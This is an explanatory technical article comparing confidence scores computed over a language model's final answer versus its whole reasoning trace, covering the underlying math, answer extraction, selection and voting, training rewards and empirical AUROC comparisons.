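# Scoring a language model's confidence on its final answer or on its whole reasoning trace

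## What is a confidence score, and which tokens can it cover?

A confidence score is a number computed from a language model's own output probabilities and used to estimate how likely part of its output is to be correct. Computing it requires no answer key and no second model to act as judge. It also takes little extra computation, because the model already produces the probabilities as it generates text. Engineers use these scores to choose among several attempts at the same question, and researchers have also tried them as the reward in training.

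Many current models write a reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), which may run to thousands of tokens, before giving a final answer that may be a single number. A confidence score can cover only the answer's tokens or everything the model wrote, and the two scores can rank the same responses differently.

### From token probabilities to a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that range from single characters to whole words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution $p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens written so far. The software draws one token $y_t$ from this distribution and appends it to the text, and then the model computes the next distribution.

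The simplest measure of confidence at one position is the log-probability of the token that the model actually wrote:

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and negative for anything less. Token entropy looks at the whole distribution instead and measures how spread out it is:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Low entropy means high confidence, so scores based on entropy put a minus sign in front. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a third measure, self-certainty, which is the divergence between a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary and the model's distribution:

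$$SC_t = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \log\big(V \cdot p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

A toy vocabulary of four tokens is enough to see all three at work (natural logarithms throughout):

| Next-token distribution | Log-probability of the top token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.92 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

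The measures agree on the order here, but with a real vocabulary they may not. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) compares two distributions. In the first, one token has probability 0.95 and the remainder is spread thinly over 49,999 others. In the second, two tokens are tied at 0.5 each. The first looks more confident, but its entropy is about 0.74 and the second's is about 0.69, so by entropy the tie counts as slightly more confident.

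Self-certainty gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, so it mostly measures how close to zero the probabilities of implausible tokens are. It also has no upper limit, so it shouldn't be read as a probability of being right. In the code-writing experiments in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), average self-certainty ranged from about 24 to about 36.

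All of these are scores for one position. To score a response, one averages them over some set of positions $I$, in the notation of Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*:

$$S = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} s_t$$

The measure $s_t$ and the set $I$ are separate choices. $S$ is answer confidence if $I$ contains only the tokens of the final answer, and trace confidence if $I$ contains every token of the response.

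### One response, two spans

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its notation with a word problem: Jane had 4 apples and ate half of them, so how many does she have now? Suppose a model writes the twelve tokens below, with these made-up probabilities.

| Token | She | ate | half | , | so | 2 | are | left | . | `\boxed{` | 2 | `}` |
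|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trace ends at the full stop, and the answer is the single token "2" inside the box. Answer confidence, measured as average log-probability, is log 0.99, or −0.01. The same measure over all twelve tokens is −0.32, a typical probability of 0.72 per token. If the model opened with "Jane", at probability 0.10, instead of "She", and the rest stayed the same, trace confidence would drop to −0.46, or 0.63 per token. Answer confidence and the arithmetic in the trace would not change.

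The 0.99 is the probability of "2" conditional on the trace, which has already stated that 2 are left. It differs from the marginal answer probability, which is the probability that the model would answer "2" to this question, summed over every trace it might have written.

Longer answers are scored the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) takes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position and averages it over the answer's tokens, which for "60" are "6" and "0". One problem in the paper asks for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs only 60% of that. The wrong answer, 60, scored 0.058 when Google's PaLM 2 model gave it immediately, while the correct answer, 64, scored 0.994 when the model worked through the steps first.

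### Finding the answer in the text

To score a model's confidence in its answer, a program must first locate the answer. In mathematics, the prompt usually tells the model how to mark it. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) uses a typical instruction: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." The command normally draws a frame around a formula, but here it gives a script a label to search for. A trace may contain several boxes, so the extraction rule in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) takes the last one and matches its braces to keep nested expressions intact. If there is no valid box, it keeps a short stretch from the end of the output. When the answer is checked, equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 must count as the same.

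Reasoning models write the trace between special opening and closing markers, which provide another boundary. The text after the closing marker can still contain more than the answer, so Zhou and colleagues treat it as a "summary" and extract the answer span from it. For models without such markers, Grünefeld and colleagues took the text after the last paragraph break as the answer, or after the last line break if there was no paragraph break.

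Some responses never reach an answer. When the reasoning models in that experiment used 2,048 tokens without closing their thinking, the researchers inserted the closing marker and allowed 512 more tokens. They dropped responses that still lacked an answer, which removed roughly a tenth of those models' samples. These long responses are probably not a random sample, so excluding them may make answer confidence look slightly better than it is. Trace confidence can be computed even for responses without an answer, because it averages over whatever text the model produced.

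Searching for the answer as a string can't reliably locate it in a trace. *TERMINATOR* (2026) points out that if the answer is 42, the number may appear dozens of times, in intermediate sums or abandoned attempts unrelated to the conclusion.

The extraction rule can matter a good deal even when the answer is short. Wang and Zhou's method uses answer confidence to choose among responses. In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) changed only how that method finds the answer. The original rule picked the last number, or the last yes or no. The replacement appended "So the answer is:" and scored whatever the model wrote next. Accuracy fell by 5 to 12 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about sports. On two sets of arithmetic problems, it often fell most of the way to the accuracy of a single response with no selection.

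Many tasks have no short answer span to find. Asked what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common, a model may reply that they served as presidents or that they occupied the White House. Both answers are right, but they share no string that a program could compare. Code is harder still because, as Jin and colleagues note, two programs can do the same job and look quite different, and checking either one means running it. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) treats the whole code block as the answer for a type of model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. But later tokens in long code answers gave noisy scores, so the method uses only the first eight masked positions. With an essay, the distinction between answer confidence and trace confidence mostly disappears, because the whole essay is the answer and its score is an average over hundreds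 of choices of wording.

### Selection and training

The oldest use of these scores is to select an answer from several responses. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses to a question and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Weighted voting instead adds up the weights of the responses that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Kang and colleagues rank the responses from most to least confident and give the response at rank $r$ a weight of $(N - r + 1)^p$. With $p = 0$ this is majority voting, and as $p$ grows it approaches best-of-N selection.

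Weighting votes well can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a question with two possible answers, which a model gets right 60% of the time. A majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If correct responses count twice as much as incorrect ones, fewer than 10 samples are enough.

Majority voting uses an alternative signal, agreement, which is the share of independently sampled responses that give the same final answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) computes it for each response as the fraction of the other responses with an equivalent answer. Agreement doesn't use token probabilities, but it requires several samples and answers that a program can compare. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that many general tasks don't have such answers.

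A system can also use a score to decide when to abstain, withholding any answer that scores below a threshold. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, but the model's own 0-to-100 confidence ratings were better for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, the differences are within the margin of error, and none of the signals was reliable enough to use alone.

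The other use is training. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, each problem comes with a reference answer, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. A label-free reward does without the reference answer. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, put a confidence score in its place and kept the rest of the procedure, group relative policy optimization, as it was. The model samples a group of $G$ responses to one question (seven, in their mathematics experiments). Each response gets a score $u_i$, and the algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

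$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u_1, \dots, u_G)}{\text{std}(u_1, \dots, u_G)}$$

Four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Regardless of whether any of the four is correct, the update makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two have no effect.

In this family of methods, every token of a response receives the same advantage (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a reward computed from the answer alone still changes the probability of the entire reasoning trace.

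### How to test a score

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines two properties of a score that are easy to confuse, calibration and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A score is calibrated if responses with confidence $p$ are correct about a fraction $p$ of the time, so calibration applies only to scores that behave like probabilities. AUROC depends only on how the score orders responses. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. AUROC can be computed for any confidence score, including self-certainty, whose values are in the twenties and thirties.

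AUROC depends heavily on which responses one compares. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling the twenty responses gives an AUROC of 0.9, because the score separates the easy question from the hard one. Within either question the AUROC is 0.5, because every response has the same score, whether it is right or wrong.

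Real data show a similar pattern. When the same researchers averaged a token-level score over complete responses from five models, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, but the AUROC for pairs of responses to the same question was 0.583. Pooling hides this weaker result because about 99% of the right-and-wrong pairs came from different questions. It is safer to compute AUROC separately for each question that has at least one right and one wrong response and then average, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) does.

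A well-calibrated confidence score can still be poor at telling correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked models to rate each of their responses as 0 or 1. After rescaling, this rating was the best calibrated of the four signals they tested, but it identified the correct response in only 52.2% of pairs. The probability that the model gave to the token "1" was less well calibrated, but it identified the correct response in 62.3% of pairs. Ten votes weighted by this probability were worth 18.6 unweighted votes, while ten weighted by the rating were worth only 11.1.

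Voting accuracy is also a poor test, because it depends on the number of votes as well as the quality of the score. If four of five responses share a wrong answer and score 1 each, and the fifth is correct and scores 2, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2 when the scores are summed. The correct response loses even though the score ranked it first.

Which test matters depends on how the score is used. A score that separates hard questions from easy ones can help a system decide when to abstain or how many samples to draw for a question. That separation doesn't help a reward in group-relative training, because the advantage formula subtracts the group's mean, which removes anything that raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a question equally. The formula then divides the remaining differences by their spread. This magnifies small differences, so scores of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699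 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. If those small differences are unrelated to correctness, the model is updated as strongly as it would be for large ones, but in an arbitrary direction.

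## How do answer confidence and trace confidence differ mathematically?

A complete response is a reasoning trace $r$ followed by a final answer $a$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and that product splits at the point where the trace ends:

$$P(r, a \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(r, a \mid x) = \log P(r \mid x) + \log P(a \mid x, r)$$

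When log-probability is the measure, answer confidence is the average log-probability of the answer tokens, while trace confidence is the average over all tokens in the response.

In the twelve-token response about Jane's apples, the log-probabilities add up to −3.90, and the answer token "2" contributes only −0.01 of that. The probability of the complete response is therefore about 0.02. The model could have worded the same solution in many ways, so the low probability of this exact wording doesn't make 2 an unlikely answer.

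Where to split the reasoning from the answer is partly a matter of choice. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, call the split "only a parsing convention". For example, counting the box command as part of the answer would move −0.05 from the first term to the second without changing the total.

### Neither score is the marginal

Someone who asks how sure a model is of an answer usually means the marginal answer probability, or how often the model would give that answer if it started again from the question:

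$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

In *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) aim to estimate this quantity and explain why the other two are poor substitutes. The probability of the complete response shrinks as the response gets longer, and most of the response's tokens serve grammar and flow and have little bearing on the answer. The probability of the answer after one particular trace depends on that trace, which tends to inflate it. The sum over all possible traces has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10^{400}$ possible traces of 100 tokens, so Li and colleagues approximate the sum using a few influential tokens from a single trace.

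A small example separates the three quantities. Suppose that 60% of a model's traces for some question arrive at 22 and 40% arrive at 24. Whichever number the trace has reached, the model then writes it as the final answer with probability 0.99 and writes the other number with probability 0.01. The marginals are:

$$P(22 \mid x) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

$$P(24 \mid x) = 0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.402$$

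Answer confidence is 0.99 for a response that reaches 22 and writes 22, and also for one that reaches 24 and writes 24. Its average over many responses is about 0.98, because one response in a hundred writes the number its trace didn't reach and scores 0.01. This average isn't the marginal probability of either answer, because each response is scored on its own answer. To get the marginal probability of 22, one has to score 22 after every trace, including those that led to 24, and average the scores.

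Trace confidence can go wrong in a different way. Suppose the traces that reach 22 have six wordings, each with probability 0.1, while the traces that reach 24 all have the same wording, with probability 0.4.

| Quantity | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the likeliest complete response | 0.099 | 0.396 |
| Marginal answer probability | 0.598 | 0.402 |

If all these responses have the same length, trace confidence ranks them by the probability of each full response and puts 24 first. The more common answer ranks lower because its probability is split among more explanations.

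Arzhantsev and colleagues make this objection to power sampling, an existing method that draws complete responses in proportion to their probability raised to a power above 1. This favors responses that were already likely. In the example, a power of 2 would cut the share of 22 from 60% to 27%, whereas squaring the marginals and rescaling them would raise it to 69%. Their alternative is designed to sample from the rescaled marginals. It samples several traces in parallel, then writes one answer by choosing tokens that are likely after all the traces in a group. It outperformed power sampling on mathematics and coding benchmarks, ran up to 38 times faster, and came close to majority voting on mathematics. Since the sampling algorithm changed along with the target, the improvement may not be entirely due to using the marginal.

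### Agreement estimates the marginal

There is a simple way to estimate the marginal, which is to sample several responses and ignore the traces. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes majority voting in these terms, as "marginalizing out the sampled reasoning paths". Each response is a random draw of a trace and an answer together, so the answer alone is a random draw from $P(a \mid x)$. If $n$ independent responses include $n_a$ with the answer $a$, then the share $n_a/n$ has the right expected value, and its variance is:

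$$\frac{P(a \mid x)\,\big(1 - P(a \mid x)\big)}{n}$$

*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show why voting can need many samples. In the example, the share of responses answering 22 has a standard deviation of about 0.155 with ten samples and 0.049 with a hundred. With ten samples, 24 gets more votes than 22 about one time in six.

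Averaging the answer probabilities instead of counting answers improves the estimate only slightly here. For each sampled trace, one computes the probability of 22 after it (0.99 or 0.01), then averages the results. This has the same expected value as counting and never has a higher variance, because it removes the randomness in drawing the answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) uses the same principle, called Rao-Blackwellization, to reduce noise in training. In this example, the variance per sample falls from 0.240 to 0.230. The reduction is small because almost all the randomness is in which trace the model writes, and once a trace has settled on a number, the final answer is nearly certain.

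Even a perfect estimate of the marginal would measure the model's tendency to give an answer, which isn't the same as the answer's chance of being right. Zhou, Tan and colleagues make this precise by scoring a confidence estimate against 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The expected squared error of agreement is its sampling variance plus a second part, which they call model error:

$$\big(P(a \mid x) - \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is correct}]\big)^2$$

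If the correct answer is 24, the model error for 22 is $0.598^2$, or about 0.36, and more samples can't reduce it.

The marginal also depends on what counts as the same answer, because the formula above treats equivalent forms as different strings. If a trace gives "8/5" a probability of 0.60 and "1.6" a probability of 0.39, answer confidence will be 0.60 or 0.39, depending on which form the model writes, even though the model is 99% likely to write the right value. Agreement avoids this problem if the program that compares answers recognizes equivalent forms.

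### Averages dilute the answer

Trace confidence does include the answer's tokens, so one might expect it to drop when the answer is shaky. But an average over the response gives the answer a weight equal to its share of the tokens. For a 500-token response with a 5-token answer, it is:

$$S_{\text{trace}} = 0.99 \times (\text{mean over } r) + 0.01 \times (\text{mean over } a)$$

Suppose the mean log-probability of a five-token answer drops from −0.02 to −1.0. The probability of the answer, given the trace, then falls from 0.90 to 0.007, but trace confidence drops by only $0.01 \times 0.98$, or about 0.01.

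A shift of 0.05 in the trace's mean moves trace confidence by about 0.05, five times as much as the collapse in the answer does. Slightly plainer wording could cause such a shift, which amounts to raising the typical token probability from 0.74 to 0.78. The same collapse in the answer would move trace confidence by about 0.1 in a 50-token response and by about 0.001 in a 5,000-token response. For a long reasoning trace, trace confidence therefore measures almost entirely the text before the answer. This dilution matters more because real traces for the same question differ in wording and method, and so in their means. If their means were equal, the answer would decide the ranking.

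Adding up the log-probabilities instead of averaging them favors short responses, because no log-probability is above 0 and an extra token can therefore never raise the total. For example, a 500-token response averaging −0.30 per token totals −150, while a 1,000-token response averaging −0.20 totals −200. The shorter response scores higher when summed, even though the longer one has the higher average.

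With averaging, however, predictable padding raises the score. If the 500-token response continues for another 500 tokens at −0.02 each, its total falls to −160 but its average improves from −0.30 to −0.16. Zhao and colleagues observed a stronger bias toward length when they trained models to minimize average token entropy than when they used self-certainty.

A method's description doesn't always make clear which tokens it scores. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcing reasoning that leads to high confidence in the model's answers, but its reward is the negative entropy averaged over every token of the response, which is trace confidence. He and colleagues list five formulas for confidence rewards, four of which cover the whole response. One of the four, from a method called RLSC, multiplies the token probabilities,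 so it depends on length in the same way as a sum of logarithms. The fifth formula, from a method called RLSF, covers only the answer and averages the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position.

### What lower entropy does to the answers

The chain rule also shows what training on each score can achieve. Let $R$ and $A$ be the random trace and answer that the model produces. Averaging the log-probabilities over all possible responses and changing the sign gives:

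$$H(R, A \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + H(A \mid R, x)$$

The left side is the entropy of the complete response. The last term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the trace is written, averaged over traces. The same total also splits the other way around:

$$H(R, A \mid x) = H(A \mid x) + H(R \mid A, x)$$

Here $H(A \mid x)$ is the entropy of the marginal answer distribution, which is low when the model keeps giving the same answer.

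A reward equal to the log-probability of the answer, given its trace, has an expected value of $-H(A \mid R, x)$. Raising the expected reward therefore lowers $H(A \mid R, x)$, which reaches its minimum of zero when each trace allows only one answer, even if different traces lead to different answers.

In the example with 22 and 24, $H(A \mid R, x)$ is 0.056 and $H(A \mid x)$ is 0.674, so most of the uncertainty about the answer comes from which trace the model writes. Suppose training raises the 0.99 to 1 and changes nothing else. $H(A \mid R, x)$ falls to zero and the reward reaches its maximum, but $H(A \mid x)$ only falls to 0.673 because the model still answers 22 three times in five and 24 twice in five. Training could also shift this split, for instance if the traces that lead to 24 end with slightly higher answer confidence, but the reward can reach its maximum at any split.

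Lowering the entropy of the complete response limits how much the answers can vary. Because $H(R \mid A, x)$ can't be negative, $H(A \mid x)$ can't exceed $H(R, A \mid x)$. If the total entropy reaches zero, the model gives the same answer and writes the same trace every time, but that answer could be 24 just as well as 22. As *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out, the entropy of complete responses treats valid and invalid reasoning symmetrically.

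The limit also has no effect until the total entropy is very low. Suppose each answer in the example has a thousand equally likely wordings, and ignore the 1% of slips. The complete response then has an entropy of $0.673 + \log 1000$, or about 7.58. If training leaves one wording for each answer, the total drops by 91%, to 0.673, but the split between 22 and 24 stays at 60 to 40.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the total by correctness instead. If $p$ is the probability that a response is correct, and $C$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, then:

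$$H(R, A \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + p\, H(R, A \mid C{=}1, x) + (1-p)\, H(R, A \mid C{=}0, x)$$

The total can fall by the same amount because the model gives fewer wrong responses, because its right responses become less varied, or because it becomes reliably wrong. The first term is zero both when every response is correct and when none is, so it isn't enough on its own to distinguish success from failure. Yu and colleagues compared six objectives for training with reference answers and found that the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. One objective drove average token entropy close to zero early on, but the resulting 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a standard set of competition math problems.

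They also warn against confusing the entropy of the complete response with the average token entropy that training software usually reports. $H(A \mid x)$ can't exceed the total entropy, but it can exceed the average. In a 1,000-token trace, the whole 60-to-40 split might come from a single choice between a plus and a minus sign. That choice has an entropy of 0.673 nats but adds less than 0.001 to the average.

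The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses to each question in several mathematics benchmarks, from models before and after training with reference answers. They computed average token entropy and also the entropy of the final answers:

| Trained model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
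| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B, 32 billion parameters | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

An entropy of 1.30 corresponds to about 3.7 equally common answers, and 0.66 to about 1.9. So these models became less predictable from token to token while their final answers became less varied. Both kinds of entropy fell in other models in the comparison, so you can't tell from a change in one whether the other rose or fell. The answer entropies are rough because the researchers counted all incomplete responses as one additional answer.

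A reward has to compare responses with one another to concentrate the answers themselves. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) group sampled responses by the meaning of their answers and reward each response with its group's share of the sample. If six of ten responses say 22 and four say 24, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, whereas answer confidence would give all ten the same reward. Once the mean reward is subtracted, as is usual, training makes 22 more likely and 24 less likely. This lowers $H(A \mid x)$, but it improves accuracy only if 22 is correct. Zhang and colleagues recognized the risk of reinforcing confident mistakes and left out questions on which the answers varied very little or very much.

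### The tokens scored and the tokens updated

The set of tokens that determines the reward can differ from the set that the reward changes. Let $S(r, a)$ be any score for a response, treated as a fixed number once the response is written, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The standard formula for the gradient of the expected reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[S(r, a)\,\big(\nabla \log P(r \mid x) + \nabla \log P(a \mid x, r)\big)\Big]$$

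The first gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make the trace more likely, and the second does the same for the answer. $S$ multiplies both. Computing $S$ from only the answer's tokens changes the value of $S$ but doesn't remove the first gradient.

In group relative policy optimization, the shared advantage replaces $S$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this treats all positions as equally responsible for the result. In the 500-token response, an answer-confidence reward depends only on the 5 answer tokens but updates all 500, including the 495 in the trace.

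Training on answer confidence can raise the reward in two ways. It can make the model surer of its answer after a given trace, or it can make the model more likely to write traces that already end in a confident answer. The second way reinforces every step of those traces, including any arithmetic mistakes.

Researchers can train reasoning tokens and answer tokens with different weights. For tasks with a reference answer $a^*$, Zhou, Liu and colleagues have the model write a trace and then compute the probability of $a^*$ after it. They weight the trace's tokens by this probability minus the average for the other traces in the group, and the answer's tokens by the probability itself. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also starts from the likelihood of a reference answer but varies the advantage within the trace. It compares each reasoning token's likelihood when the prompt includes the reference answer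 with its likelihood under the original model, and gives more credit to tokens that fit the answer better. The adjustments average to zero, so they move credit between tokens without changing the trace's total.

Using a fixed reference answer also changes what the reward measures. Every trace now gets a score for the same answer, so the average over traces is exactly the marginal probability of that answer:

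$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(a^* \mid x, r)\big] = P(a^* \mid x)$$

If the reference answer is 24, a trace that reaches 24 scores 0.99, a trace that reaches 22 scores 0.01, and the average score across traces is 0.402.

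## Which score better separates right answers from wrong ones?

Which score works better depends on how real models behave when they make mistakes, so algebra alone can't settle the question. In direct comparisons on competition mathematics, answer confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than trace confidence does, when both are averaged per token. The difference almost disappears when the scores are used to weight votes, and a whole-response score can do about as well as answer confidence if it sums the log-probabilities instead of averaging them. Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's largest systems.

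### Picking one solution out of several

*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores. Its answer score is the mean probability of the tokens inside the answer box. Its trace score is perplexity, $\exp(-S)$, where $S$ is the average log-probability of all the tokens in the solution. Lower perplexity means higher trace confidence, so ranking solutions from lowest to highest perplexity is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest $S$. The paper also tested prompting the model to rate the solution out of five, and measuring the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether the solution is correct.

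The scoring model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The first test used RewardMATH, which has one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each problem, all written by other models. The correct solution had to get the highest score. In the second test, Qwen wrote and scored 16 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. The researchers then either kept the solution with the highest score or took a vote across all 16, weighted by their scores.

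| Score | RewardMATH, pick 1 of 10 | MATH500, pick 1 of 16 | MATH500, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer probability | 27.12% | 72.2% | 79.2% |
| Whole-solution perplexity | 2.07% | 55.8% | 79.0% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 16.56% | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Rating out of five | 13.25% | 64.0% | 78.2% |
| Random pick or unweighted vote | 10% | – | 78.2% |

On RewardMATH, selecting solutions by answer confidence does far better than chance but still gives a wrong one almost three times in four. Selecting by perplexity finds the correct solution in only about 2% of problems, compared with 10% for random selection, so perplexity systematically ranks wrong solutions above correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that perplexity suffers because it includes many irrelevant tokens, but these would only add noise, which doesn't explain a result below chance.

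The most likely reason is that Qwen is scoring text written by other models. Perplexity is low for text that resembles what Qwen would write, so a correct solution in an unfamiliar style loses to a wrong one in a familiar style. Something about the correct solutions also seems to lead scorers that read the whole text to rate them low, since four of the ten trained classifiers in the comparison, including one the researchers built from the same Qwen model, also scored below 10%. Answer confidence is less vulnerable to style because it scores only the few answer tokens and uses the rest of the solution as context.

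Differences between the models that generated the responses can't explain the second test, because Qwen generated all of them. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model solves 71.2% of MATH500 with a single response per problem. Choosing among 16 responses by answer confidence therefore gained about one percentage point, or five problems, while choosing by perplexity lost about 15 points. Different sampling settings might explain a little of this, but not a gap that large.

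It is odd that trace confidence did so much worse than no selection at all. Li and colleagues tested the same model on problems from the same source and found that the average token probability of the whole response ranked a right response above a wrong one 69% of the time, although they compared responses to different questions. The most predictable of 16 responses may often be a bad one, perhaps because it repeats itself. The experiment may also have picked the least confident response by mistake. Perplexity is lower when the model is more confident, so it has to be reversed before the highest score can win, and the description of the experiment doesn't include that step. Until someone repeats the test, the 16-point gap between the two scores is better read as evidence that answer confidence is a safe choice than as a measure of how bad trace confidence is.

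The paper also argues for answer confidence on theoretical grounds. On closed-ended tasks, a solution is correct exactly when its final answer matches the reference answer, so the probability of a correct solution is the probability of producing that answer. But this is the marginal probability of the correct answer, which is different from answer confidence.

Stronger models tended to be better judges. With the same scoring method, the 14-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 reached 32.71%, 40.17% and 38.51% on RewardMATH, while the best of the trained reward models compared reached 37.27%. Across eight Qwen and Llama models, the correlation between accuracy on MATH and success on RewardMATH was 0.83.

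A model can still get better at judging solutions without getting much better at solving problems. Du and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own solutions, one correct and one incorrect according to the reference answer, choosing the pairs with the largest differences in answer confidence. After two rounds, its RewardMATH score had risen from 27.12% to 38.72%, level with the 72-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.2% to 75.0% after the first round, then fell to 71.4% after the second.

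Among correct solutions, high answer confidence also didn't mean a solution was more useful for training. A Llama model trained on correct solutions to the MATH training problems learned more from those with the lowest confidence than from those with the highest.

### Why voting hides the difference

In the weighted vote, answer confidence and perplexity differ by 0.2 percentage points, or one problem out of 500. Both are within five problems of a plain majority vote. From this column alone, the choice of which tokens to score would seem not to matter.

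This is because the weights hardly differ. Suppose that nine of 16 responses share a wrong answer, each with a mean answer probability of 0.95, and the other seven give the right answer, each with 0.99. Weighted by these scores, the wrong answer gets 8.55 votes and the right one 6.93, even though every correct response scores higher than every wrong one. The correct responses would need about 1.29 times the weight of the wrong ones to win, and two probabilities close to 1 can't differ by that much. Dividing all the weights by their total, a common way to normalize them, wouldn't change the result.

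The rank-based weights of Kang and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend on the order of the scores, not their size. So a near-tie in a vote weighted by raw probabilities is weak evidence of which score ranks responses better.

In the same table, taking the most common answer among 16 responses worked better than using either score to pick one response. This unweighted vote solved 78.2% of the problems, six percentage points more than picking the response with the highest answer confidence.

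### Comparing answers to different questions

Li and colleagues report the broadest results, covering nine open models on three datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of logic, mathematics and common sense). They took one response per question, dropped those without an answer they could extract, and sampled equal numbers of right and wrong responses, up to 500 of each. They scored either the answer or the whole response by averaging or multiplying its token probabilities. Multiplying probabilities ranks responses in the same order as adding log-probabilities.

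For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, the four combinations had these AUROCs:

| Tokens scored | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.777 | 0.780 |
| Whole response | 0.686 | 0.794 |

Averaging across tokens makes answer confidence look clearly better than whole-response confidence, while multiplying makes the two look about equal. The choice barely affects the answer score, because answers are only a few tokens long, but it makes a difference of 0.11 for the whole response. Multiplying favors short responses, and the wrong ones in this experiment tended to be longer, so the product partly measured length.

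The pattern varies across datasets. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only one of the nine models trained to write long reasoning traces, so the table below lists its AUROC separately, next to the mean of the other eight models' AUROCs. The last column is agreement among five samples.

| Models and dataset | Answer, averaged | Answer, multiplied | Response, averaged | Response, multiplied | Agreement |
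|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, GSM8K | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
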